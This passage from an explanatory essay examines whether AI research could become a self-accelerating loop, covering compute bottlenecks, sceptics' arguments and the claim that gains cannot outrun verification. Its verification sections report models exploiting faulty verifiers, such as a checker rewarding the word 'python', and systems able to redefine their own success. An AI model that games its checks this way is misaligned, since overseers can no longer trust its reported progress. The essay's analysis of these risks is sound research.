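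2. **Capability.** Across many models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **The threshold.** For the product to reach 1, each index point has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.
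4. **What has happened so far.** Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's researchers have since reported producing four times as much with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

The loop therefore has a little over half the threshold strength. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

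The result depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Putting each into the same calculation and leaving everything else alone gives very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pretraining only) | 0.4 | 42% |
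| 2.5-fold (frontier models, pretraining only) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The two lowest estimates, from Gundlach and colleagues, are probably too low because they leave out everything developers do after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has happened. Since the result depends on which estimate is used, "below the threshold" is a weak conclusion, and better data on recent models could reverse it.

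The 9% is also uncertain, and probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes how much more people produce, and people are only one input to research. If their work makes up a third of the total effort, quadrupling it raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per index point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, but it doesn't require unusual assumptions.

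Another way to estimate the missing number doesn't rely on people's own reports of their productivity. Older studies imply that making an AI researcher one index point better is about as useful as running 15% to 30% more copies of the original. How much that adds to research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, which no company publishes. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on them to reach the threshold.

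AI's share of the research is clearly rising, however. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. For the calibration, this means research effort must be growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. But as AI does more of the research, each improvement in AI also adds more to research effort.

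An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average is still 9%, but the latest models would be adding about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is further evidence that AI makes a difference. But it measures the pace of progress while staff and chips were also growing, so it can't directly replace the 9%.

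### What happens if the chips run out

Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop depends on whether research labour can take the place of experiments. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a week and enough chips to test all ten, and AI researchers then raise the number of ideas to 100. If every idea needs a full test, labour and compute are complements, and the laboratory still tests ten ideas a week while the other 90 go untested. If the AI researchers can work out which ideas will fail, or test each one with a tenth of the compute, labour and compute are substitutes, and the extra labour makes up for the missing chips.

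Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows how much a laboratory's research output rises if AI multiplies its labour while its chips stay the same, assuming that labour starts with a third of the weight in research and experimental compute with two-thirds.

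| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 126 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, extra labour can raise output by at most half, while at 2 there is no limit. Ho and Whitfill's baseline is the middle case, an elasticity of 1. Only a third of the research effort then responds to better AI, so an explosion on fixed chips requires *r* to be above 3 rather than above 1. None of their own estimates of *r* is that high. Of the fields in Forethought's collection, only logic solvers and algorithms in general would meet the higher threshold.

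Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages, compute and chip prices. Compute became much cheaper while pay changed little, and the companies shifted strongly towards compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. The estimated elasticity was about 2.6, high enough for an explosion to be possible even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

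The answer reverses if research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best models, rather than on raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, but companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.1, effectively zero. Better algorithms don't help either, because they get more out of the same chips in the experiments and the frontier training run equally. A company that trains a better model with the same chips also has to run its tests on better models, so it can't run any more tests than before.

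Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version but said it had not changed their minds by much. They had to guess much of the data. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always spent the same multiple of its training compute on research. This is close to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

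Another reason to expect trouble is that some of the most valuable algorithmic inventions so far help mainly when a developer has a lot of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more compute.

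AI companies were scaling up, which may have led their researchers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for different algorithms. But Forethought raises the possibility that each increase in compute opened up a new set of easy discoveries. If so, no new sets would appear with a fixed supply of chips, and returns could fall more steeply than they ever have.

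### Ways round a shortage

Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement let researchers train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. This reply holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if they always have to test near the frontier. The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu differ on this point.

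There is some evidence that small tests can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. However, it is easier to predict how a known recipe will behave at a larger size than whether a new idea will work there, and some of the tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun probably won't work in larger models.

AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could look for bugs before a run starts, think harder about which ideas to test, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. If nine out of ten experiments currently teach researchers nothing, choosing perfectly would let a company run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. The company could make that gain only once, and further progress would then depend on learning more from each useful experiment.

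More efficient inference would free some chips for experiments. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, according to one informal analysis that Forethought cites, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. But once the AI systems doing the research use only a small part of the compute, making them more efficient frees very little. Research could also move towards scaffolding and prompting, where tests need almost no compute, though those gains may run out sooner.

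Each of these replies makes it less likely that a shortage of chips would stop progress soon after full automation, but none shows that progress could keep accelerating for many doublings. Progress could accelerate for that long only if several of the replies continued to hold at once, or if somebody found a kind of AI that needs far less experimentation.

The remaining way around the problem is the economic loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue at AI companies about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is clearly already at work in individual companies. They add that most of the money still comes from investors rather than customers, so whether better models lead to more chips depends partly on what investors expect.

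This loop is slower than the software loop, and local opposition to construction can slow it further. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026. Spending also can't triple every year forever, since it would eventually exceed what the whole economy produces.

### The sceptics' case

Most sceptics accept that AI will speed up its own development and doubt only that the process will run away. Naam, for example, expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, attributes four arguments to him: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips, and progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

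Later evidence has weakened the last of these points, which Naam made in September 2026. METR reported in November that the pace at Anthropic had probably doubled. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is close, accept that progress has accelerated. But they argue that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. METR's finding is consistent with their argument, because a company can speed up by spending more even while the return on each dollar falls.

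Naam's point about short tasks has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from inside AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied that the latest models could manage tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The gap widened between June and October. This is mainly evidence about automation, but it also matters for the calibration. If benchmark scores run far ahead of usefulness in real research, a one-point gain on an index made of benchmarks adds less to research than it appears to.

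The software engineer Steve Newman made the general argument much earlier, when GPT-4 was the leading model. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* begins with a hypothetical company that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, makes more profit and eventually takes over the world. No company has done this, because a dollar of research often returns less than a dollar. For example, a firm that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and pays $5 million for a 3% more efficient process saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. Newman also describes other feedback loops that never led to runaway growth, such as teachers training teachers and engineers using fast chips to design faster ones.

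These examples show that feedback alone is not enough, and nobody who has done the mathematics disputes that. They are weaker evidence about AI, because in both cases people remained the scarce input. Training a better teacher did not produce a thousand copies of that teacher the next day, and faster chips did not replace the engineers who designed them. Newman acknowledges this limitation and finds it conceivable that AI clearly better than human researchers could set off rapid acceleration within months or years.

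Newman also named four things to watch, so this is one of the few sceptical essays that later events can test. The first was whether progress continues only because spending on research keeps growing exponentially. Progress still depends on such growth, which by Newman's standard counts against a takeoff. The second was whether AI moves beyond routine coding to higher-level research. It has begun to do so: Claude agents have designed every experiment in a project whose goal people had set. The third was AI's dependence on human-written training data, which reinforcement learning has reduced. The fourth was whether running AI stays cheap as it improves. A given level of performance has become much cheaper, but companies have responded by using far more AI.

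In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but argues that friction will use up much of the gain. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One source of friction is that AI is good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Another is the politics over who gets compute, since people will keep making that decision however good the models become.

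Lambert argues that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also very similar, so extra copies tend to repeat the same attempts. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law from computer design, under which the sequential part of a job limits the benefit of doing the rest in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 agents finish the job about 9 times faster than one, and 10,000 agents only 10 times faster.

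The strongest evidence against this comes from mathematics, where thousands of agents have evidently worked productively on one problem. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Smith recounts that Dwarkesh Patel thinks large numbers of agents will succeed in AI research too, because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel adds that today's models already work at about ten times human speed.

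The comparison with mathematics leaves out the demand for chips. A mathematician's agents need compute only to think and to check their proofs, whereas an AI researcher's agents also need it to train models, and 10,000 of them would compete for the same machines. The comparison therefore supports Patel's view on labour but offers little evidence about a shortage of experiments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls many of the objections interesting and compelling, and agrees that the models' poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

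The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson thought that machines might one day make the whole economy grow far faster, but he doubted that a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. In his view, progress comes from a great many small innovations, which companies copy and buy from one another, so no project can improve much faster than the world around it. Yudkowsky replied that a project able to improve its own intelligence would not have to wait for the others.

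AI improves through many small innovations, much as Hanson expected, but only a few companies, two or perhaps three by Lambert's count, can afford to build the best models. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described this combination. If those companies keep copying one another, they might accelerate together. Yudkowsky would then be wrong about a lone winner, but the acceleration would be no slower. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence about who would benefit from an explosion than about whether one can happen.

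### Experiments that could narrow the range

More modelling will not settle this, because the models differ mainly in their assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. One would give different teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations each team finds. Another would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test how many still work in large ones. A third would measure how much of the progress credited to algorithms really came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion on a fixed supply of chips would look less likely.

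Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of both research labour and compute. This is expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour, which a company can increase or reduce at will. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey would be worth doing, but its answers probably wouldn't distinguish the important cases. In the laboratory from the earlier table, doubling the labour raises output by 20% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 30% if it is 2, and no manager can judge a difference that small. With a thousand times the labour, output is 1.5 times as high if the elasticity is 0.5 and 126 times as high if it is 2. An informative experiment therefore has to use very large increases in labour, which is a good reason to use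 AI agents. A company could give some teams 100 times as many agents as others and hold each team's chips fixed for several months. People who don't know which team produced which method could then test the methods on larger models.

Only a few companies have enough compute for that last step, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. The companies could more easily provide much of what outsiders need. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, how much compute they used to train models released since 2024, and what share of technical advances came from AI. The training compute figures alone would help show whether efficiency is growing 3-fold or 10-fold a year, and so whether the threshold is nearer 15% or 7%.

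## The argument that gains cannot outrun the means of checking them

Estimates such as the 15% threshold count real gains in efficiency, but an automated laboratory has only its test results to go by. If those results are misleading, the laboratory will build its next model on changes that don't work, and no researcher will be there to notice. This leads to an objection that applies even if ideas and chips are plentiful:

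1. A self-improving loop keeps the changes its verifier approves.
2. A verifier that makes mistakes approves some changes that are not improvements and blocks some that are.
3. The harder the loop searches for changes that pass, the more of these mistakes it finds.
4. Lasting gains therefore stop where reliable checking stops.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is true of some mistakes but not others, and the fourth follows only if the verifier never gets better.

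### How false improvements get through

Suppose 1 proposed change in 100 is a real improvement, and the verifier is right 95% of the time on good and bad changes alike. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are real improvements, and the verifier approves 95 of them. It also approves 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 approved changes, about 16%, are real improvements, because bad proposals greatly outnumber good ones.

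More tests or a better test can change this figure a great deal:

| How the laboratory checks 10,000 proposals | Real changes accepted | False changes accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 95% accurate | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two independent tests, each 95% accurate | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Three independent tests, each 95% accurate | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| One test, 99% accurate | 99 | 99 | 50% |
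| One test, 99.9% accurate | 100 | 10 | 91% |

If every test takes the same effort per change, the extra tests add little work, because only 590 changes reach the second test and about 115 reach the third. But they help this much only if their mistakes are independent. If a fifth of the false approvals come from a blind spot that every test shares, 99 false changes get through however many tests the laboratory runs, and real ones never make up more than about half of those approved. AI judges do share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes.

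The share of accepted changes that are real improvements also depends on the quality of the proposals. If 1 in 10 proposals is a real improvement, 68% of those that pass a single 95% test are real. If only 1 in 1,000 is real, the share falls to 2%. As improvements get harder to find, a verifier that used to be good enough may no longer be, unless better AI researchers also make fewer bad proposals.

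An unreliable verifier doesn't stop the loop by itself, because a laboratory can make progress even if only 16% of the changes it accepts are real improvements. If most of the 495 false changes do nothing, the laboratory still benefits from the 95 real ones. It falls behind only if the harm from the average false change is more than about a fifth of the benefit from the average real one.

### Mistakes that a system can learn to exploit

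The third step of the objection is about optimisation. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes reduce the strength of the training signal to *J* = 1 − (false approval rate) − (false rejection rate). In the example, *J* is 0.9, so the model learns more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier, but still in the right direction. If *J* is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if *J* is negative, it learns the wrong thing.

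Other mistakes depend on something the model can control, such as a phrase or a format. Training rewards the model for producing it, so the model produces it more often, and a rare mistake becomes common. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left a model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from using it. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to what will happen during training.

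Selecting more strongly on a verifier's scores magnifies the verifier's errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a method that weights each candidate answer by the verifier's score raised to a power α. If the verifier overrates an answer by 10%, that answer gets 1.1 times the weight it deserves when α is 1, but 2.6 times when α is 10. The paper recommends treating α as a measure of how far to trust the verifier.

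The errors a verifier misses also set a minimum error rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases and the verifier misses a quarter of those errors. Correcting every error it catches still leaves the model wrong in 5% of cases. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) predicts that this minimum can be higher if the model also trains on the answers that pass, because it then learns to imitate the missed errors. Every internal measure could improve while users get worse answers. This prediction is theoretical, and the paper did not test it with a full-sized model in an improving loop. It did find that a much stronger model makes subtler errors, so a fixed verifier catches fewer of them. The objection is strongest here, because successful self-improvement would itself make a fixed verifier less effective.

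### What a model can learn from its own judgement

A loop with no outside check has to rely on the model's own judgement. This can work for a while, because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes one way to measure it, which is to collect several answers to each question, let the verifier choose one, and compare the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of a single attempt. If a model gets 40% of questions right at the first attempt and 55% when it chooses among its own answers, the gap is 15 percentage points.

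*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives that a model trained on the answers it prefers gains at least the size of the gap, minus whatever it loses by imitating those answers imperfectly. With a gap of 15 points and a loss of 3, the model in the example would rise from 40% to at least 52%. This works only if the model produces varied answers and its judgement favours the good ones.

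By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about the outside world that the data did not contain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain that self-training can still improve a model by bringing out knowledge that is already in it but hard to reach. Calculating the probability a model assigns to a given answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer can require an impractically long search. Training can do that search in advance, so that the model gives its most probable answer straight away. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

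Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. If it answers many times, the most common answer is almost certain to be right, so training on that answer makes its first attempt more reliable. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the same procedure trains it to give the wrong answer, and sampling more answers won't correct this.

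Sharpening also stops producing gains after a while. In experiments by Song and colleagues, models with more pretraining had a larger gap relative to their room for improvement, but the gap closed within a few rounds in both small and large models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the model itself converges towards a sharper version of the original model, succeeding early and collapsing later. For some kinds of knowledge, there may be no gap to start with. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a gap for factual knowledge appears only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training.

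A model that learns only from its own judgement therefore faces something like a ceiling on how far it can improve. But there would be no reason to limit an automated laboratory to the model's own judgement.

### What an outside check adds

An outside verifier can give a model information it lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly generates data, discards whatever an outside verifier rejects and retrains on the rest. Retraining without the verifier can make the model steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse, but retraining with it can improve the model because each yes-or-no verdict carries some of the verifier's knowledge.

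The improvement ends at what Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, but the answers the verifier approves centre on 11. A model that starts at 14 moves towards 11 and stops there. A model that starts at 10.5 also ends up at 11, so the verifier makes it worse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model reaches 11, but not the endpoint. Yi and colleagues proved this for linear regression, a simple method for fitting lines to data, and saw similar patterns in small neural networks. The result is the clearest mathematical support for a ceiling, but it assumes that the verifier never improves and that no new measurements arrive.

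Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, doubt that language models can reach a singularity by training on their own output. But they also show that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero without stopping the error from shrinking towards zero as well. In their simple model, each generation is a mixture of outside data and the previous generation's output. The error disappears over time only if the outside shares add up to a total that grows without limit. If the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total keeps growing, and only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total levels off, and at least half of the error always remains.

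Zenil and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from isolation. A system that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its ideas to independent tests may need no people at all, but the results can still show that its ideas are wrong. An automated laboratory could therefore keep outside checks without people, though the objection is often stated as if removing people removed all such checks.

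### Why no checker can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes a further argument from the theory of computation. It treats an AI system as a program that proposes a replacement for itself. An automatic checker compares the two programs and must always reach a verdict. The paper proves that if the proposal can be any program, no checker can be both reliable (never approving a change that isn't an improvement) and complete (never rejecting one that is).

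The proof works even with a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the proposal itself. If the checker approves the proposal, the new program outputs 0 and is no better than the current one. If the checker rejects it, the new program outputs 1 and is better. The checker is therefore wrong in both cases. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way.

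The same problem arises even in an easier task, where the checker can read the code that generates a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which the only possible improvement is a program that succeeds exactly when the checker doesn't choose it.

Randomness doesn't help either. If a checker flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and choose the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. Keeping the checker secret may prevent an AI system from writing the troublesome program, but the program still exists. The theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person, because a person's judgement is not part of a fixed computation.

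The guarantees hold again if the laboratory considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and judges each by what it does within a fixed number of steps. The checker can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referential trick fails because running every proposal to its limit takes the checker longer than any one proposal is allowed, so a proposal that tried to run the checker inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

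These guarantees cover only what the program does within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how misleading that can be. In a ten-task version of their example, a program can solve every task at the start, but too slowly for the benchmark, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve with unlimited time has fallen from ten to five. The checker's verdicts on the benchmark were correct every time. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

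The impossibility theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on whether AI can improve itself. They rule out a checker that is right about every possible program, whereas a self-improvement loop only needs one that is right often enough about the changes it considers. Programmers fix bugs every day even though no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

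A system can also give up on finding every improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected performance. It misses infinitely many real improvements that it cannot prove, but that would not matter much if it found enough others.

Gains can be limited more severely if the expected number of harmful changes a system ever accepts must stay finite, however long it runs. The risk allowed on each change must then keep shrinking. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a checker that classifies changes statistically when safe and unsafe ones partly look alike. As the checker becomes stricter, it also rejects more of the good changes. If the permitted risk falls quickly enough, for example as 1/*n*² for the *n*th change, the total benefit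 is finite too. This limit does not apply to a verifier that can prove changes safe. The safety requirement makes sense for changes that might be catastrophic, but it is far too strict for a faster training method that a laboratory can undo.

### MetaRSI's laws

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, describe a system called MetaRSI-v1 and propose five laws of self-improvement. One is that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement can happen. To test it, they counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and ranked the fields on a five-step ladder by how people check the work:

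1. Running software tests or matching exact answers
2. Simulation
3. Reproducing a reported result
4. Carrying out a laboratory protocol with instruments
5. Expert judgement with no agreed right answer

All but two of the loops were on the first three steps of the ladder. In the 17 fields with data on model capability, the link between easier checking and more loops remained strong after controlling for capability (the correlation between step and number of loops was −0.67). The link between capability and more loops, after controlling for ease of checking, was weaker (0.45) and not statistically significant.

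This is good evidence that researchers build loops where checking is easy, but weaker evidence that they couldn't build them elsewhere, since they naturally start with the easiest cases. A correlation of 0.45 across 17 fields is also too imprecise to show that capability doesn't matter. And the number of loops in a field doesn't measure how far each can go.

Another of the laws is that no loop creates capability and every gain is imported. Tan and colleagues count a verifier's ruling as an import, along with documents, instrument readings and notes from human experts. A laboratory that measured the loss of each new model would therefore be importing information all the time, even with no people involved. The law rules out improvement without outside input, but it does not rule out ignition or show that AI cannot improve itself without people.

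The imports can also be very small compared with the capability that results. The rules of Go that AlphaGo Zero started from, for example, fit on a page. Similarly, in much AI research, the code, the training text and the random starting numbers largely determine how a training run will turn out, but nobody knows the result until the run has finished. In such cases, the laboratory mostly needs compute from outside.

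The law about trust is the most useful for judging an automated laboratory. If a system can change its own definition of success, its score may rise because the system has improved or because the definition has become easier to meet, and nobody can tell which from inside the loop. Tan and colleagues therefore keep the final evaluation out of the system's reach. Another law is that a description of a system goes out of date whenever the system changes, so the need to measure it again limits the pace of improvement. The last is that the same skill takes more resources to use in scaffolding than in the model's weights.

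### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a system's knowledge of itself limits how far it can improve itself. Their "introspection threshold" is modelled on von Neumann's critical size for machines that build machines. A system above the threshold can use a description of itself to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and change its own code. They conjecture that only such a system can keep modifying itself without human intervention.

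Zhang and colleagues show that introspective programs can exist, using the same theorem, Kleene's recursion theorem, that Moser and colleagues use to show that perfect checkers cannot exist. An introspective program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps and then pass the result to an evaluator and a procedure that makes changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models can sometimes monitor or predict their own behaviour, but nobody has shown that they have complete access to their own workings.

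The conjecture is a weak reason to expect that AI laboratories will stall. It proposes a necessary condition in a formal model, and Zhang and colleagues say that meeting the condition would not guarantee better performance. An automated laboratory also doesn't need a model that understands its own weights. It can copy the weights, change the training code, run the new version and measure what happens. If that counts as simulating itself, the laboratory may already be above the threshold; otherwise, useful progress may not require reaching it. Either way, the laboratory still needs a good evaluator, so the conjecture doesn't change the verifier problem.

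### Replies to the objection

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, while multiplying them to check takes a fraction of a second. Likewise, finding a mathematical proof can take much longer than running it through a proof checker. In such fields, a system can get far beyond what people can do and still be able to check its answers.

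AI research is only partly like this, because testing a new architecture fairly can take far longer than thinking of it. As Zenil and colleagues point out, once proposals are easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding which of them work. The reply is therefore strong for mathematics and some kinds of programming, but weaker for research that needs the largest experiments.

AI can also build better verifiers by writing more tests, looking for ways to cheat and training models that specialise in finding mistakes. In the earlier example, raising the verifier's accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts false approvals from 495 to 99, so improving the verifier can be worth more than improving the system it checks. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses better verifiers for itself, and proves a limit on how much worse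 its choice can be than the best one available. But the system can choose only from a fixed pool, so the guarantee compares its choice only with other verifiers in that pool.

The new verifier must itself be checked. This need not lead to an endless series of checkers, because testing a verifier takes far fewer reliable answers than doing all its work. A laboratory could test the verifier on 500 changes known to be useless and count how many it approves. A verifier with a 5% false approval rate would pass about 25 of them, and one with a 1% rate about 5. The laboratory would have to keep the collection secret from the system and update it as the system's mistakes became subtler. Gupta and Joshi find that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of what self-judging systems lose, though it doesn't always stop a model from exploiting a faulty verifier.

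AI laboratories already have outside checks on their work, including a model's loss on text it has never seen and whether a program runs correctly. The loss doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, and a program that crashes has failed however good it looks. For the core feedback loop, this is the best reply to the objection, because researchers can use the loss to measure the algorithmic efficiency that drives the loop. The checks are incomplete, since a lower loss on a small model may not carry over to a large one, and a program can pass its tests and still be insecure. But they are good enough to support a great deal of progress without human judgement.

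Human science also advances despite fallible checks. Reviewers approve bad papers, and many published results turn out to be wrong. Zenil and colleagues argue that when science is reliable, it is because measurements, failed replications and contradictions can expose mistakes later. Automated research could have the same protection, since later work would often fail if it relied on a false result. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found a similar tolerance for error in a small arithmetic experiment. Models trained on data selected by a verifier outperformed the original model when the verifier scored about 0.6 or higher, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect verifier.

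This reply shows that checks don't have to be perfect, but scientists have had time to correct their errors. An automated laboratory that adopted hundreds of changes a day might build several generations of models on a false result before anything went wrong. It might also search through thousands of variations to find the one a reviewer will accept, which scientists don't usually do. Such a laboratory would need better checks than human science has, or would have to stop regularly to retest what it had adopted.

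### A ceiling, a slower pace or an uneven frontier

The objection shows that a model can improve only so far if it learns just from its own judgement or keeps optimising against a fixed, biased verifier. It doesn't show that the same is true of a laboratory that can run experiments and improve its tests. The fourth step of the argument wrongly treats the limit of today's checking as permanent.

A slower pace is more likely. By Amdahl's law, if checking takes a fifth of each development cycle and the laboratory cannot shorten it, progress can become at most five times faster. Some checks are also slow by nature. To find out whether a system has become a better improver in the sense of Liu and colleagues, a laboratory has to let it work on the next generation and see what it achieves, which takes at least one generation time. A benchmark might give an early hint.

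Self-improvement will probably be uneven. It should go furthest in mathematics, programming and training efficiency, where checks are easy to run and hard to fool, and less far in work that only experts can judge. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that the systems with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to have the most reliable verifiers. Because AI research includes a lot of checkable work, AI systems could still get better quickly at improving AI, even if they progress slowly in other fields.

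Chen and colleagues also point out that better verifiers would not solve the problem of deciding which questions are worth testing. A verifier can reject poor ideas without suggesting a good one, and a laboratory could keep making real, well-tested improvements to a method it should have abandoned.

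## What experiments with self-improving systems have shown

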